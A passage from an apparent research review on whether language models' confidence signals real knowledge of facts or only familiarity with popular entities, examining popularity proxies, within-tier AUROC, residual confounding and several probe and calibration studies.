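This measure needs no two-way choice and no assumption about the shape of the distributions. On trivia questions, four models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30. The model whose confidence depends only on popularity gets 0.28, near the top of that range, so this measure too has to be computed within each popularity tier, where that model would score zero.

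### Three readings of a remaining signal

If a study does all this and still finds a within-tier AUROC of 0.65, the model might be responding to differences in familiarity that page views don't capture. It might also be detecting that a particular fact is stored, or checking the answer it has produced.

The first reading is hard to exclude because a model's familiarity signal need not follow popularity closely. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) trained probes to estimate how familiar an entity is before the model answers. The probes separated real entities from invented ones in every model family. Their scores correlated with popularity at 0.28 to 0.57 in two families adapted to Polish, but at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Holding popularity constant in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 would leave nearly all of the familiarity signal in place, and that signal could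 be mistaken for knowledge of individual facts.

A same-entity design controls for familiarity with the name but not with the topic. A model's training text may include a lot about Napoleon's schooling without the model retaining the name of the academy. If the model is still highly confident when asked for that name, it is responding to the topic, much as people in the multiplication experiments responded to familiar numbers. Showing that the model can detect whether the fact itself is stored would require questions whose topic is common in the training text but whose answer is rare. The signal should also be present before the model writes anything.

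The third reading instead predicts that confidence should change when the answer changes and the question stays the same. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on 1,929 trivia questions by showing Gemma 3 27B wrong answers that another model had written. Gemma's ability to reject them rose from a d′ of 2.57 for plausible wrong answers to 5.08 for absurd ones. The subject's fame cannot explain the difference, because every question appeared with every type of answer.

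Another experiment left the question intact and replaced the model's internal representation of its own answer with an average over other answers. The model's ability to detect its errors fell from a d′ of 1.17 to 0.09. A model relying on the subject's familiarity should have kept some of this ability, because the subject's name was still in the question. The averaged answer may have disrupted the model in other ways, but restoring the original activations at a single point, the line break after the answer, recovered about 74% of the loss.

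When Gemma checked its own answers, it endorsed 98% of the right ones but also 68% of the wrong ones, so the check misses most of its errors. The fame of the answer, rather than of the subject, can also influence the check. When the correct choice was "None of the Above", the models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. A same-entity design would not remove that bias, because two answers about one person can differ greatly in how well known they are.

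## How well page views and text counts measure familiarity

A model that uses the familiarity heuristic responds to how familiar a name is, which depends mainly on the model's exposure to it. Researchers can seldom count exposure, so they use tiers, matched pairs and regressions to control for a proxy, most often Wikipedia page views. If the proxy is poor, one of two subjects with equal page views may be far more familiar to the model than the other, and the control fails with no visible sign.

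### What each proxy counts

| Proxy | How researchers compute it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the entity's Wikipedia page over a chosen period | Interest can arise after the model's training text ends |
| Language editions | Number of Wikipedias with a page on the entity | Small numbers, many ties, every language counts equally |
| Links or statements | Facts in a knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, that describe the entity or point to it | Editors cover some topics and cultures far better than others |
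| Entity count | Occurrences of the entity's name and aliases in training text | Shared names add false matches, and pronouns go uncounted |
| Co-occurrence | Passages or documents that mention both the subject and the answer | The passage may not state the fact |

Page views are a meaningful measure of a model's familiarity with an entity only if they cover the right dates. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counts views only through the end of 2024, when the training text of the models it studied ended. Later news can multiply a page's views, as with Greenland, without changing that text. The available statistics begin in July 2015, so the counts may understate the popularity of people whose fame peaked earlier.

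Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, had no access to their models' training text, so they measured popularity by the number of languages in which an entity has a page. Among questions about who directed a film, the median film had pages in 22 languages when ChatGPT answered correctly and in 18 when it did not. Counts this small leave many ties, and they give a page in Icelandic the same weight as one in English.

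Some knowledge-graph proxies come from software that matches names in text to database entries. *OpenTapioca* (2019), for example, estimates an entity's popularity from how many Wikidata statements and language editions it has, and from its PageRank, a score that rises when well-connected entries link to it. These numbers partly reflect how thoroughly Wikidata's editors have covered an entity. In *KGHaluBench*, a test of factual errors built on Wikidata, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn that the database under-represents non-English entities and marginalised topics.

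Counting an entity's name in the training text is an imperfect measure of exposure, because a text search can match the wrong entity or miss mentions that don't use the name. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an American football team or an animal, and a passage about the Buffalo Bills may call them only "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labelled the mentions of about 7 million entities in English Wikipedia and compared searches of those labels with ordinary text searches, using a language model to judge samples of the retrieved passages. As the searches returned more passages, the share that concerned the entity fell to 84% for exact, case-sensitive names and to 27% when the search ignored case and included aliases. It stayed at 97% or above for searches of the labels. Aliases found some extra mentions, but the irrelevant passages they added outweighed the gain.

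A raw count of a name in text may still be useful, because the heuristic responds to names, whereas page views are counted per entity. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build knowledge bases, gives the example of "Donald". Donald Trump is very popular, but "Donald" alone more likely refers to Donald Duck. An obscure politician with a famous namesake has few page views but a familiar name. Counting every match for that name wrongly includes mentions of the namesake, but the total could be closer than page views to what the model responds to.

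Counting how often two entities appear together in text comes closest to measuring a model's exposure to a fact about them, and Gottesman and colleagues found that this count tracked accuracy better than page views did. But a film also appears together with its producer, and those mentions don't teach a model who directed the film.

### Page views against 7.4 trillion tokens

Mozafari and colleagues could compare page views with exposure directly because OLMo's training text is public. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens and sampled 5,000 entities from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, artworks and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, and counted how often each entity's name and remaining aliases occurred in the training text. They kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest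 from each type, for a total of 2,000.

They also asked two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, how popular the entities were. In one version, the model scored each entity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the other, the model chose the more popular of two entities. The researchers took the majority choice from three attempts and used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, to turn the choices into a ranking. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with exposure, averaged over the five types.

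| Measure | All entities | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 7B model, paired choices | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 32B model, paired choices | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The correlation of 0.76 is high largely because the sample leaves out the middle 4,600 entities of each type. A proxy that always placed the 200 most exposed entities above the 200 least exposed, but ordered the entities within each group at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.75 with exposure. Mozafari and colleagues take the result as support for page views, but it mostly shows that page views can separate heavily covered entities from barely mentioned ones, and popularity tiers need finer distinctions.

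The correlation also varies by entity type. Among the most exposed entities, page views correlated with exposure at 0.70 for locations but only 0.16 for artworks, possibly because many artworks have ordinary words or phrases as titles. The GPT-4.1 filter checked only aliases, so a little-known song with a common phrase as its main title could still have a very high count.

An earlier check gave a similar overall figure. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the popularity of 525 concepts with their counts in The Pile, a public training corpus, and found a rank correlation of 0.81. One of its three least popular concepts was "Dark Souls (video game)", with 49 occurrences. Dark Souls is well known, but few people write "(video game)" after its name, so the low count probably reflects the wording of the label.

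### Why correlations fall in a narrow range

Page views look much worse within each group than across both, but some of that drop would occur even if they were just as accurate. Any correlation weakens when the entities being compared are more alike. If *r* is the correlation over the full range, and *u* is the spread of exposure in the narrower group divided by its spread overall, the expected correlation in the group is

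$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.76, a group with half the overall spread would have a correlation of about 0.50, and a group with a tenth of it about 0.12. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, so it is only a guide for rank correlations. Still, a proxy that works equally well for all entities could have a correlation of 0.10 among the least exposed ones if their exposure is nearly the same.

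The models' paired choices reached 0.28 and 0.31 on the same least exposed entities, which suggests that the narrow range of exposure isn't the whole explanation. Page views therefore miss differences in exposure that the models' choices partly detect. Even 0.31 is low, which may be partly due to errors in the text counts, since a few false matches can reorder entities that hardly appear in the text.

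### How little the proxies agree

Studies that use different proxies for popularity may be controlling for rather different things. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how teaching a model one altered fact damages its knowledge of other facts. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of facts in their knowledge graph that have it as the answer. To validate this measure, they compared it with page views during 2024 and with name counts in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles for 35,868 entities.

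| Pair of proxies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Graph links and page views | 0.24 |
| Graph links and text count | 0.31 |
| Page views and text count | 0.35 |

Graph links and text counts agree better at the very top. The United States came first on both, and eight of the ten entities with the highest text counts were in the top tenth by graph links. Lower down, ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 links in the graph but appeared only once in the sampled articles. ESPN is very unlikely to appear only once in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, so a matching error seems more likely than real obscurity.

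These correlations are far below the 0.76 from OLMo, partly because the studies were designed differently. Zhang and colleagues kept only the middle of the range, and their text sample of about 100 million tokens is roughly 1/74,000 of OLMo's training text, so many of their counts must be very small. But the lowest correlation, between graph links and page views, doesn't involve the text sample.

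Combining proxies has limited benefit. Robertson and colleagues combined seven statistics into one popularity score: page views, language editions, linked entities, identifiers in other databases, page length, statements and references. They fitted the weights to the answers of 34 models, then estimated each question's difficulty from popularity and the kinds of fact it asked for. On questions held out from the fitting, estimated difficulty correlated at −0.40 with the models' scores. Scores on single questions are noisy, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't reach a correlation near −1. But all seven statistics describe an entity's Wikipedia page or Wikidata entry, and averaging them can't remove errors they share.

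### What a noisy proxy leaves inside a tier

Suppose the earlier two-tier model is 80% accurate with high confidence on subjects that appear often in its training data, and 20% accurate with low confidence on an equal number that appear rarely. If researchers could sort the subjects by exposure, the model's AUROC within each tier would be 0.5.

They sort by page views instead, which puts 20% of the subjects in the wrong tier. With one question per subject, 100 questions in the high-view tier come out like this:

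| Subjects in the high-view tier | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 often seen | 64 | 16 |
| 20 rarely seen | 4 | 16 |

The 68 right and 32 wrong answers form 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 64 × 16 = 1,024 of them. Another 64 × 16 + 4 × 16 = 1,088 are ties, and in the remaining 64 the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Counting ties as half gives

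$$\frac{1{,}024 + 544}{2{,}176} = 0.72$$

The low-view tier gives the same figure by symmetry. The pooled AUROC is 0.80, so controlling for page views removes only 0.08 of the 0.30 that familiarity adds above chance. A reader who took the within-tier score at face value would conclude that this model has substantial knowledge of individual facts, when it has none.

The leak shrinks slowly as the proxy improves:

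| Subjects in the wrong tier | Correlation of tier with exposure | Within-tier AUROC from familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 12% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call this residual confounding. It is separate from the leakage caused by wide tiers, and the check for that leakage doesn't detect it. If every subject in a tier has the same page views, page views score exactly 0.5 there, and the control looks perfect. Narrower tiers and closer matching don't help, because even exact matching on page views leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance in log exposure, where *r* is the linear correlation between log page views and log exposure. When *r* is 0.76, that is 42%.

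Placing subjects in the wrong popularity tier inflates the within-tier AUROC less when accuracy changes less with exposure. At Gemini-3-Pro's recall rates, familiarity alone gives a pooled AUROC of only about 0.64. If page views misplaced 20% of the subjects, familiarity alone would still give a within-tier AUROC of about 0.59, which is as large as many of the signals researchers might hope to find after controlling for popularity.

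Researchers can use an open model, OLMo, to estimate how well familiarity still predicts correct answers within page-view tiers. They can sort their planned questions into tiers and compute OLMo's within-tier AUROC, using each subject's exposure count in place of confidence. If the counts reach an AUROC of 0.60, a familiarity heuristic could do about as well, so a confidence AUROC of 0.60 would not be evidence of anything beyond familiarity. The estimate is probably too low, because errors in the counts lower the AUROC.

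### When nobody can count the training text

The companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish their training text, so researchers can only estimate the leak for those models from an open model. An open model is a reasonable substitute where the training texts overlap heavily, as they probably do for English Wikipedia, but a doubtful one for licensed books or recent news.

Researchers can estimate counts from a model's internals when its weights are public but its training text is secret. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how well a linear formula could reproduce the model's step from a subject to its answer, for instance from John Lennon to the Beatles. The formula works better for frequent facts. From this measure, they trained a predictor of answer counts on OLMo, then applied it to GPT-J,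 an older model whose training text they could check. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average and 42% for a predictor based on answer probabilities and accuracy.

A tenfold error is too large for most popularity tiers, and individual estimates can be much further off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's mother. When Merullo and colleagues trained the method on GPT-J and tested it on OLMo, its estimates of how often subject and answer appear together were barely better than guessing the average (68% against 67%).

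The remaining option is to ask the model which names are well known. In the OLMo experiment, the larger model's choices between pairs of names tracked exposure slightly better than page views did overall, and clearly better among the least exposed entities. The smaller model's direct scores were worse than page views overall. Paired choices are therefore the better method, but comparing all pairs among 400 entities of each type took about 4.8 million prompts, so a larger study would have to sample pairs. Ni and colleagues, who used popularity to correct overconfident answers, also found that a model's own popularity estimates were a reasonable substitute for outside counts.

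It is less clear what such a judgment measures. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models' judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity, but they report only correlations with exposure. These show that the larger model's paired choices track exposure better than page views do, not how closely those choices track page views. As Li and Shi's results suggested, a model may be reporting public fame, which it can infer from what it has read, rather than its own exposure.

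Differences between a model's sense of familiarity and its actual exposure may not matter much for a control. The heuristic depends on the sense of familiarity, so holding that constant addresses the problem directly. The greater risk is over-control. A model may rate a person as well known partly because it can recall facts about them, and matching on the rating would then remove some real self-knowledge. It makes sense to run the analysis twice, once controlling for page views alone and once adding the model's familiarity ratings. If the remaining signal hardly changes, familiarity is a less likely explanation for it. If the signal mostly disappears, the cause could be either a heuristic that page views missed or self-knowledge that controlling for the ratings removed.

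### Tier boundaries that suit the model

Questions about entities with the same page views can be easy for one model and nearly impossible for another. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured this with "threshold popularity". They sorted PopQA questions from most to least viewed and recomputed accuracy on all the questions so far as they moved down the list. The threshold was the popularity at which this running accuracy fell below 60% for the fifth time. Using the fifth drop makes the result less sensitive to a few unlucky answers near the top.

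Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and reduces its prediction error most by storing facts that recur often. Below some frequency, a fact isn't worth the space. In their theory the threshold frequency falls with model size *M* as

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where α describes how quickly the model's error on ordinary web text falls as it grows. They tested this by training models on 10,000 invented biographies that appeared with very different frequencies, mixed into web text. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 and the experiment gave 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times larger learns facts about 14 times rarer.

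On PopQA, threshold popularity also fell roughly as a power of model size in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, but at a different rate in each. Tiers with fixed boundaries therefore suit some models and not others. Suppose a study divides subjects at 1,000 and 10,000 monthly views. A small model with a threshold of 50,000 may get nearly everything wrong in the lower two tiers, and a large model with a threshold of 500 may get nearly everything right in the upper two. It is hard to measure self-knowledge in a tier where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

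Narrow tiers help most where a model's accuracy changes fastest with popularity, because small differences in familiarity best separate right answers from wrong ones there. The threshold roughly indicates where this region is, though accuracy at the threshold itself is usually below 60% because the running figure includes all the easier questions above it. Researchers should locate the region with a separate set of questions, because tier boundaries chosen after seeing the test answers could be tuned to produce a high score. To compare two models, they can make the tiers narrow enough for both and use the same tiers and weights for each.

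Model size is a poor substitute for measuring the threshold. When Gu and colleagues used their formula in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from its threshold, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Two models of equal size can evidently have very different thresholds. A strong model's accuracy may also stay above 60% all the way down to the least-viewed subject, in which case the data contain no threshold for it. The procedure then returns the lowest popularity in the dataset, and the study needs questions about more obscure subjects.

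## Confidence and popularity as rival predictors of correctness

Researchers who have a model's confidence, the subject's popularity and the answer's correctness for each question can compare how well confidence and popularity predict correctness. They can compute AUROC within popularity tiers, or combine the two predictors and measure how much each adds to the other.

### High scores in every tier, but not for truth

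*SpanUQ* reports AUROC by popularity tier, with biography subjects sorted by monthly Wikipedia page views. Its probe uses the activations of Qwen3-14B, an open model, as the model processes text it has written. The probe identifies each passage that makes a single claim and estimates how uncertain the model is about that claim.

| Monthly page views | Biographies | Claims | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
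| Over 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.953 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.951 |
| Under 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.937 |

Differences in fame within a tier are very unlikely to produce scores this high. But the scores measure how well the probe predicts whether the model will contradict a claim when sampled again, not whether the claim is false. To label a claim, the developers had the model write 20 more responses to the same prompt, and a judge model checked whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or left it out. The label, which uses no outside source, is the share of contradictions among the responses that supported or contradicted the claim. AUROC measures how well the probe identifies claims for which that share is at least half. Agreement among samples is itself a standard confidence score, so the table shows how well one confidence score predicts another.

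The labels do have some connection with truth. Five people judged 2,000 claims drawn from the whole benchmark, which also includes trivia and explanatory questions, and their verdicts matched the labels 89.4% of the time. However, only 18.6% of the claims were wrong, so calling every claim correct would have matched 81.4% of the verdicts. People also found that 22.3% of the claims with high contradiction rates were correct. Together, these percentages imply the following breakdown:

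| Human verdict | Samples mostly contradict the claim | Samples mostly support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11.2% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 3.2% | 78.2% |

About 40% of the errors are therefore claims that the model's other samples mostly support. A probe that reproduced the yes-or-no label perfectly would score 1.0 on the benchmark, but its AUROC against the human verdicts would be only about 0.78. A probe that reproduced the exact contradiction rate would probably do somewhat better against them. Errors that the model repeats could be much more common for famous people than for obscure ones. The tier scores wouldn't show this, and neither would the human verdicts, because they aren't split by popularity.

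The tier scores do support the narrower conclusion that the probe can identify which claims the model would contradict if it wrote the biography again, and that it does so about as well for obscure people as for famous ones. The gap of 0.016 between the top and bottom tiers may be noise. If 30% of the claims count as uncertain, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives that gap a standard error of about 0.01. The formula assumes that the roughly 25 claims in each biography are independent, so the true error could be larger.

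Part of the probe's score may come from differences between kinds of claims. In a biography of the actor John Derek, the probe assigned high uncertainty to an invented birth name, birth date and parentage, and almost none to facts about his career. A probe could produce these scores by learning that birth dates and parentage in model output are often invented, without detecting whether the model has accurate information about John Derek.

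The scores also come from a trained probe, which did much better than the model's own reports. Across all kinds of text, the probe had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.593 for the model's stated confidence. This comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage, because the model gave one rating for a whole response and so could not rank the claims inside it.

### Confidence follows the answer more than the subject

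Ni and colleagues compared models' answers with the truth. They asked who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and where a basketball player was born (13,309). They tested six models, all old by now: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

They counted language editions for the model's answer as well as for the subject, and counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both (co-occurrence). They then computed the partial correlation of each measure with confidence, controlling for the other two, separately for right and wrong answers. The calculation uses ranks, so a few extremely famous names can't dominate it.

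The results for wrong answers are more informative, because any rise in confidence among them must come from something other than being right. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the models. It leaves out Qwen2.5 on basketball, where the three models were right less than 8% of the time.

| Measure | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
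| Popularity of the answer given | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Co-occurrence of subject and answer | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer when Wikipedia often mentioned it together with the subject. The subject's own fame mattered little. This result is evidence against a simple familiarity heuristic, at least when confidence is measured as answer probability. But it may understate the effect of fame. Famous films appear alongside more people than obscure ones, so controlling for co-occurrence also removes some of the effect of fame.

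The correlation between co-occurrence and confidence in wrong answers was no weaker in larger models. From the 7-billion to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.20 to 0.23 for films and from 0.22 to 0.24 for songs.

Correlations between confidence and popularity were mostly weaker among correct answers, but we can infer little about the models from this. ChatGPT's average confidence on films was 0.986, and when nearly every answer gets the same confidence, there is hardly any variation for popularity to explain.

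None of these correlations directly measures how well confidence predicts correctness after controlling for popularity, because they hold correctness constant instead. A model could add ten points of confidence to every famous answer and still perfectly distinguish right answers from wrong ones that are equally famous.

### What each predictor adds to the other

Ni and colleagues next trained small neural networks to predict whether an answer was right. A network given only the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.840, almost the same as raw confidence (0.839), because rescaling a score hardly changes how it ranks the answers. A second network, also given co-occurrence, reached 0.877. Both networks had the same design, training questions and training procedure, so the gain came from co-occurrence rather than the network's flexibility.

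The figures above come from samples that Ni and colleagues balanced whenever a model got more than 75% or less than 25% of its answers right. Co-occurrence also raised AUROC on the original mix of answers, from 0.835 to 0.876. When the researchers trained the networks on one model's answers and tested them on another's, it raised AUROC from 0.830 to 0.861. The gain shrank to 0.017 when they trained on one type of question and tested on another, such as films and then songs.

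They also compared right and wrong answers from the five open models within each quarter of the confidence range. For films, the number of articles mentioning both the subject and the answer was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, by an average of 10 to 16 depending on the quarter. The fame of the answer alone hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

These results show that popularity improves predictions based on confidence. Confidence carries a signal beyond popularity only if it also improves predictions based on popularity. Ni and colleagues did not test this with matched networks or report an AUROC for it. They did report a cruder measure called alignment, which is the percentage of answers that a yes-or-no prediction classifies correctly. Confidence alone reached 77.1%.

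| Popularity measure | Alone | Combined with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| Popularity of the answer given | 64.1% | 78.7% |
| Co-occurrence of subject and answer | 79.0% | 82.6% |

Adding confidence to a predictor based on the subject's popularity gains 13.4 points, while adding popularity to a predictor based on confidence gains only 0.8. Confidence therefore contains a lot of information about correctness that the number of language editions does not.

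The comparison is less clean than the AUROC test. The popularity measures alone used a single cut-off, while the combined predictions came from a neural network, so some of the 13.4 points could be due to the network. But a network given only confidence had the same alignment as a simple cut-off on confidence, which suggests that the network's extra flexibility matters little. The more serious doubt is that language editions are a poor measure of familiarity, and confidence may be a better measure of it.

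Adding confidence to co-occurrence helps less. It raised alignment by 1.9 points for films and 1.2 for songs, but by 7.8 for basketball players. The small gains for films and songs don't show that confidence is mostly familiarity with the fact, because co-occurrence measures more than familiarity.

### Co-occurrence partly checks the answer

Wikipedia's article on a film usually names the director. If a model gives the right name, at least one article is likely to mention both the film and the answer. If the model names a different director, there may be no such article. Counting the articles that mention both is therefore a rough way of checking the answer against Wikipedia.

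The counts in Ni and colleagues fit this description. For the five open models, the median wrong answer about a film or song appeared with the subject in at most one article. The median right answer appeared with the subject in 11 to 24 articles for films and 27 to 56 for songs. On films, co-occurrence alone had an alignment of 87.6%, against 81.9% for confidence. This difference might be expected, because co-occurrence is counted from encyclopedia articles, while confidence comes from the model alone.

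The check works badly for basketball players, because few articles mention both a player and the player's birth city. The median was 3 or 4 articles for right answers and 1 or 2 for wrong ones. For these players, co-occurrence had an alignment of 62.0%, below the 68.7% for confidence. A wrong answer can also pass the check as correct, such as a film's producer in place of its director.

Most of the benefit disappeared when Ni and colleagues used each model's own estimate of co-occurrence instead of the real count. Adding the estimate to the model's confidence raised alignment from 77.1% to 78.2%, whereas adding the real count raised it to 82.6%. If co-occurrence mainly measured how familiar the model was with the fact, the model's own estimate might have done nearly as well. The difference suggests much of the rise in AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 comes from information outside the model.

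Wide tiers can also mislead. Ni and colleagues grouped questions by how often the subject and the correct answer co-occur. Within each group, accuracy was higher when this count was large relative to the subject's popularity. If the count were constant within each group, this would mean that models do better on less popular subjects. But their partial correlations, which control for the exact count, never show such an advantage, and for films they range from 0.09 to 0.32 in favor of more popular subjects. The likely explanation is that counts still vary within a group, so questions with a high ratio tend to have higher counts.

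### Confidence against popularity by AUROC

An older experiment allows a more direct comparison of confidence and popularity, because it gives an AUROC for each on the same questions. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of Llama-2 on questions about films, songs, basketball players and football teams. Ni and colleagues later reused the first three subjects but asked a different question about the players.

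They mainly studied a probe that predicted whether the answer would be right, using only the model's attention to the subject's name across all layers. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. They measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages linked to the subject's Wikidata entry, mostly one per language. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. The last column is estimated from the published figures.

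| Question | Popularity | Attention probe | Confidence | Confidence at equal popularity (lowest estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's year of birth | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Team's founding year | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Film's director | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Song's performer | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that confidence predicted correctness better than popularity did in all twelve combinations of model and question, with an AUROC 0.06 to 0.22 higher. But they did not compute AUROC within popularity tiers, and their combined predictor added attention to confidence, not popularity.

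A standard statistical model can partly fill the gap. Suppose that confidence and popularity, suitably rescaled, follow bell curves with the same spread among right answers as among wrong ones, and have the same correlation *r* in both groups. Then the AUROC of confidence among equally popular subjects is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_c - r z_p}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right), \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

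where $z_c$ comes from the AUROC of confidence, $z_p$ from the AUROC of popularity, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The published results don't include *r*. However, when confidence has the higher AUROC, no value of *r* can bring the result below

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{z_c^2 - z_p^2}\right)$$

For the football teams, $z_c$ is 0.954 and $z_p$ is 0.706, so $\sqrt{z_c^2 - z_p^2}$ is 0.64, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. Across all twelve combinations, the lowest estimates range from 0.72 to 0.91. If the statistical model is roughly right, confidence was still a substantial predictor of correctness at equal popularity, even in these old language models.

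That signal could still be familiarity. The lowest estimate occurs when *r* equals $z_p/z_c$, which is what we would see if popularity were just a noisy copy of whatever confidence tracks. Confidence might then track only the model's familiarity with the name. For football teams, this explanation requires a correlation of 0.74 between the number of linked pages and familiarity among equally correct answers, which is quite plausible. For film directors, it requires a correlation of only 0.19, so the number of linked pages would have to be a very poor measure of familiarity. The explanation also fits Ni and colleagues' finding that the subject's popularity adds almost nothing to confidence, since confidence would already contain the information about familiarity that popularity provides.

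The attention probe has the same ambiguity. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that attention to a basketball player's name also predicts the player's popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 on players left out of the fitting. Some of the probe's success may come from detecting popularity. But adding attention as a predictor alongside confidence raised the AUROC for film directors from 0.75 to 0.80, so attention to the name contains some information about correctness that the answer probability lacks.

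If popularity accounted for most of the pooled AUROC, question sets with a wide range of popularity should tend to produce higher AUROCs. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports mixed results. For GPT-4o, the best score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 on PopQA, which covers a wide range of popularity, and 0.68 on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.70 on PopQA and 0.79 on TriviaQA. The two sets differ in much besides popularity, so these results don't establish how much popularity contributes, but they do show that a wide range of popularity doesn't guarantee a higher pooled AUROC.

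### Comparing whole entities

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* compares its probe, KEEN, with page views as predictors of how many questions about an entity a model will answer correctly. The test used subject entities from PopQA, with about five questions each. Across six models, KEEN's score correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views.

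The gap shows that the model's activations contain information about an entity that its page views do not. It does not show whether this holds for individual facts, because KEEN scores only whole entities.

The gap also depends on the scale used for popularity. The researchers used raw page views, which are poorly suited to an ordinary correlation because a few celebrities have enormous totals. In a separate test on biographies written by Vicuna 13B, raw page views correlated with factual accuracy at 0.37. When the researchers took logarithms and applied a threshold, the correlation rose to 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN kept its lead for the other models and on the question-answering test, but the Vicuna result shows that a probe can look much better than popularity simply because popularity was on the wrong scale.

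KEEN may be measuring familiarity, only more accurately than page views do. When the researchers trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, KEEN's scores for those entities rose, while scores for other entities tended to fall. The extra training changed the model's exposure to the entities but not their page views. So a probe like this could outperform page views by a wide margin and still be responding to how much the model has read about an entity.

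### When precision falls as popularity rises

Popularity can inflate a pooled score only if it predicts correctness, and for recent models generating free-form text it sometimes barely does. *Beyond Questions* asked models to state everything they knew about an entity. The table groups entities into tiers by their number of Wikidata statements and gives the precision of the models' answers in each tier, judged against reference texts. The last column, calculated from the published precisions, gives the AUROC of the popularity tier as a predictor of whether the reference texts support a model's claim, assuming equal numbers of claims from each tier.

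| Model | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more | AUROC of tier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

With about 500 statements per tier, the fall for GPT-5.4 is a little over two standard errors, and the rise for DeepSeek V3.2 is more than three. The small change for Llama 4 Scout could easily be due to chance.

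Some of the statements that lower precision may still be true. The judge model was given only ten retrieved passages for each statement, and in the benchmark's main experiment it labeled 44% of statements as neither supported nor contradicted, and only 7% as contradicted. A famous entity has more true facts than ten passages can cover, which could lower precision in the top tier. That limit alone can't explain the GPT-5.4 result, because DeepSeek V3.2 was judged under the same limit and its precision rose.

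Another possible explanation is the prompt, which suggested that a very popular subject might call for 50 to 100 facts or more, and an obscure one for only 5 or 10. To follow this instruction, a model has to include facts about famous subjects that it is less sure of. In a separate test, *Beyond Questions* varied the suggested number of facts, and GPT-5.4's precision fell from 66% with the smallest range to between 52% and 55% with most of the larger ones.

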